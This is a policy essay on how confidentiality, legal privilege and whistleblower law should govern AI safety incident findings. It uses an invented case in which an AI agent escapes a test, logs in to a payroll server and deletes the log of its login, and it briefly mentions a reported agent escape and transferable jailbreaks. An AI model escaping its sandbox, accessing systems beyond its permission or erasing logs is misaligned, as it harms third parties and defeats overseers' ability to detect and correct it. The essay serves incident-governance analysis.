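Confidentiality keeps a safety finding from people who could use it, but they don't all need the same parts of it. In the invented payroll incident, an AI agent left a test, logged in to a payroll company's server and deleted the record of the login from its own log. An engineer had skipped a sandbox check after a manager sent a memo telling teams behind schedule to postpone such checks. Suppose the engineer told investigators in confidence that three other teams were also skipping the check, because people who asked for more time lost the best projects.

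### What each group needs

The payroll company needs to know quickly that an agent got in, which files it saw and how it logged in. With these facts, the company can change its password without knowing why the engineer skipped the check. The people whose salary records are on the server need less detail, but they may need to hear about the breach even if the payroll company would rather not tell them.

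A court can also get most of what it needs from the facts. A judge can decide a claim from the logs, the memo and testimony from each side's experts, as long as those experts can examine the saved copy of the model. A person with a small claim might not be able to afford an expert, but would at least know where to look if they could read the withheld analysis.

Regulators need the analysis more, because they have to judge whether a repair will stop the incident from happening again. If the company told them only that it had closed the connection, they would not know about the other three teams. Even if they knew, they might not be able to do much. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

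Legislators need to see patterns across many incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, but that the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But a report need only contain a short statement of what happened, so legislators could count the incidents without learning why they kept happening.

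Outside researchers need the analysis and enough data to check it, and they often can't repeat a test themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research. It also cites evidence that a trick for getting around one language model's safeguards can work on many others. Rival developers' models may therefore have the same flaw, so those developers need to know what caused a failure.

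Customers can manage without the analysis if the facts they receive include which versions of the model have the fault and what the company has changed. The public has the broader question of whether it can trust the company to test its models. The memo would help answer that, but only the analysis would show that skipping checks had become a habit.

### Protecting a witness or protecting a company

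A promise of confidentiality protects the engineer from her employer, which could otherwise dismiss her for what she said. A privilege over the company's own analysis would protect the company from everyone else, including the payroll company, regulators and customers, but would do little for the engineer. The company could also waive the privilege only for flattering findings.

Air forces and private companies have similar conflicts of interest when they withhold safety findings. But after a serious crash, an air force must also hold a legal investigation, and it answers to officials who can order the findings released. A private company has no such obligations unless a law creates them, and it has shareholders to consider. This difference is the best reason not to copy the whole military model.

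Bommasani and colleagues describe companies whose public statements contradicted their own safety research, which outsiders could not see. Tobacco companies' studies confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing doubt. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence and led to a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such predictions as uncertain or speculative.

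Neither case involved an accident investigation, so a privilege limited to particular incidents would not have covered this research. The tobacco case shows why that limit matters. If companies could label all their research on a product's dangers as privileged safety analysis, future plaintiffs might never see similar documents.

The usual reply is that companies without protection will write less down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, makes this argument from experience. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own records. After eight years, this has mostly not happened. He blames liability, because plaintiffs' lawyers can use a detailed and honest account of a failure. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media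 addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records help a careful company. It cites research on the nuclear industry, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good documentation can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

Both arguments could be right because they concern different documents. A record showing that the company required a second sandbox check would probably help it in court, at least if people followed the rule, but an investigator's note that managers rewarded people for skipping the check would not. The interviews with cyberattack lawyers, many of whom discouraged written reports, are the best evidence that fear of lawsuits affects documents like the investigator's note.

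Companies can keep plenty of records and still leave out the bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, despite formal compliance, in Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

Fear of lawsuits is a reason to limit how courts use an analysis, but it doesn't justify hiding the analysis from regulators or other developers. A company might also fear a fine, but a ban on basing penalties on the analysis would address that fear. The company would still dislike the publicity, but that is a much weaker reason for the law to protect it.

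### Could a confidentiality rule silence a justified warning?

Suppose the company reads the protected report and does nothing about the other three teams, so the engineer decides to tell California's attorney general. If her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, state law protects her when she reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But under that law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves mass casualties or enormous damage, and a few skipped checks might not qualify.

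She may have a better argument if the company broke the law. According to METR's (2026) guide to the main AI safety laws, all employees in California can report suspected violations, and a large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Her protection could therefore depend on whether the company's framework promised a second sandbox check.

A contractor in her position would have less protection, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. LawAI notes that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000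 per violation, although an employee can also sue.

The engineer could first use the anonymous internal channel that California requires large developers to provide. The company would have to update her every month and tell its board about the reports every quarter. This might be enough if a manager had kept quiet, but not if the directors already knew.

Whistleblower protections vary by state. One Illinois provision does not specify who must receive a disclosure, so METR thinks it may cover an employee who goes to the press. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

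The U.S. Congress has put whistleblower protections into more than fifty federal statutes besides the main one for government employees, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but it has not passed one written for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees, former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager that a company has failed to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early December.

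If Congress also created a safety privilege, Grassley's bill might not protect employees who disclose privileged reports. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and it overrides contracts and employment conditions but not duties under another statute. If the privilege law made it an offence to disclose a protected report, a company could argue that an employee who gave one to a regulator had not acted lawfully.

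A privilege law would therefore need an explicit exception for people who take the facts or the analysis to a regulator, an attorney general or Congress. The engineer should also be free to repeat anything she knows firsthand. A colleague's confidential statement is a harder case, because disclosing it breaks a promise to that colleague. The law could at least apply the same limits on using the statement to the official who receives it.

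A rule may frighten people who don't know it has an exception. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report a GAO finding that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when nobody can enforce them. They also describe how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

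The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself. One of its fiscal 2024 cases ended in an $18 million penalty. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add a similar ban to Grassley's bill and protect employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. Any confidentiality form the engineer signs for the inquiry should state prominently that she may still go to the authorities.

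Someone also has to be able to assess what a whistleblower reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that a whistleblower programme must process tips as well as attract them, and LawAI thinks California's agencies need access to more specialised expertise.

### What each safeguard fixes and costs

If facts can never be privileged, a company cannot hide a launch memo by giving it to the protected inquiry. This rule hardly hinders honest investigators, but it is less useful when there are too many facts to search. Anthropic had to search about 481 million records for incidents, and an outsider with the same records and no guide might find nothing. A company could supply an index, but that would partly reveal what its investigators thought was important.

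The worst loss is probably that people in danger aren't warned. A payroll company, for example, might keep its default password because nobody has told it about a break-in. Immediate notice to anyone in danger prevents this, and the notice doesn't need to discuss causes. Some early notices will be wrong, and the company may go to the press before anyone understands what happened, but those problems seem small compared with a second break-in.

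A publication deadline stops a company from investigating indefinitely. If the deadline is too short, the company may publish a wrong explanation or describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. It could also meet the deadline by publishing somewhere obscure. In a comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores noted that Alibaba researchers had disclosed an agent's escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and that the media did not notice for months. Reports should therefore go into a public register.

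Protection could also expire. The Air Force may release findings after 30 years, but by then findings about an AI model would have little practical use. Releasing them after five years would be more useful to other developers. But if an injured person could still sue then, lawyers would write every report with that date in mind. The ban on using the analysis in court could therefore last longer than the ban on publishing it. Protection for confidential statements should probably never expire, because the engineer who gave one may still be working in the industry.

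Legislators and auditors with access to a company's safety findings could check whether it had acted on them, which outsiders could rarely do with the Osprey. METR explains that Illinois will require developers to give auditors all reasonably necessary materials, but will let developers restrict copying and require auditors to read documents on company premises. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but each extra reader still makes a promise of confidentiality harder to believe, so auditors and legislators should normally see the analysis without names.

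An independent custodian could keep a dated copy of the protected report. This would stop the company from rewriting the report after a lawsuit began, or pretending that an ordinary memo had been part of it. The custodian would need money and technical staff, and it would need very good security because its files would describe many companies' weaknesses in one place.

Protection for safety reports should not cover crimes or false statements. If the company told customers that every other team had completed its checks, a court should be able to see the finding that contradicted it. Plaintiffs would then have a reason to allege lying in every case, so a judge should read the report in private before deciding whether to release it. The exception for crimes should also be narrow. If it could cover skipping a check, the engineer would say nothing, but an exception for deliberate harm or concealment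 would probably not deter her.

Publishing counts of reports and fixes has few downsides, and could have drawn earlier attention to the Osprey's unresolved risk assessments. But a company that reports 40 near misses may look worse than one that reports two, even if the only difference is that it is more honest. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report problems, such as bad reactions to vaccines, even when reporting is mandatory. Publishing how many fixes are overdue, and by how long, would be more useful than publishing totals. Companies would also have to count the same things. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House in June 2026, would define terms such as hazards, accidents and safety incidents as part of a path to federal reporting, according to McGregor.

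### Two packages for the payroll incident

Lawmakers could combine these safeguards in many ways. The two packages below are examples, and both would need new laws. They share several rules because those rules do little to discourage candour.

| Rule | Candour package | Openness package |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Never privileged | Never privileged |
| Notice to the payroll company | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
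| First public report | Facts only, within 30 days | Facts only, within 30 days |
| Confidential statements | For safety use only, with no expiry | For safety use only, with no expiry |
| The company's causal analysis | Regulators, auditors and some legislators can read it; rivals get a sanitised version | The company publishes it within 90 days, without names or dangerous details |
| Use of that analysis in lawsuits and penalties | Banned for ten years | Allowed |
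| Independent custodian | Holds the statements and the analysis | Holds the statements |
| Crimes and false statements | A judge can lift the protection | A judge can lift the protection |
| Reports to the authorities by employees | Protected | Protected |
| Counts of reports and overdue fixes | Published every year | Published every year |

Under the candour package, the report would probably explain that four teams had skipped the check because people who asked for more time lost good projects. A regulator could order the company to stop similar tests until every team had caught up. The payroll company could use the logs and the memo to support a claim. But the public might never learn that the problem went beyond one team unless the open inquiry discovered this independently.

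Under the openness package, the company would know that plaintiffs would read every sentence. Its lawyers might prefer to write that teams "did not complete sandbox checks consistently", which is true but would not help anyone prevent the next escape. If the investigators insisted on a fuller explanation, customers and rivals could learn from it, and the company would find it harder to ignore. The engineer's colleagues might also guess who had talked.

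The memo makes the openness package look better in this case. Without the memo, investigators would depend on what the manager and the engineer were willing to say. Both packages would protect their statements, but only the candour package would make it fairly safe for the company to write down what the statements implied. After a few years under the openness package, managers might also learn not to put such instructions in writing.
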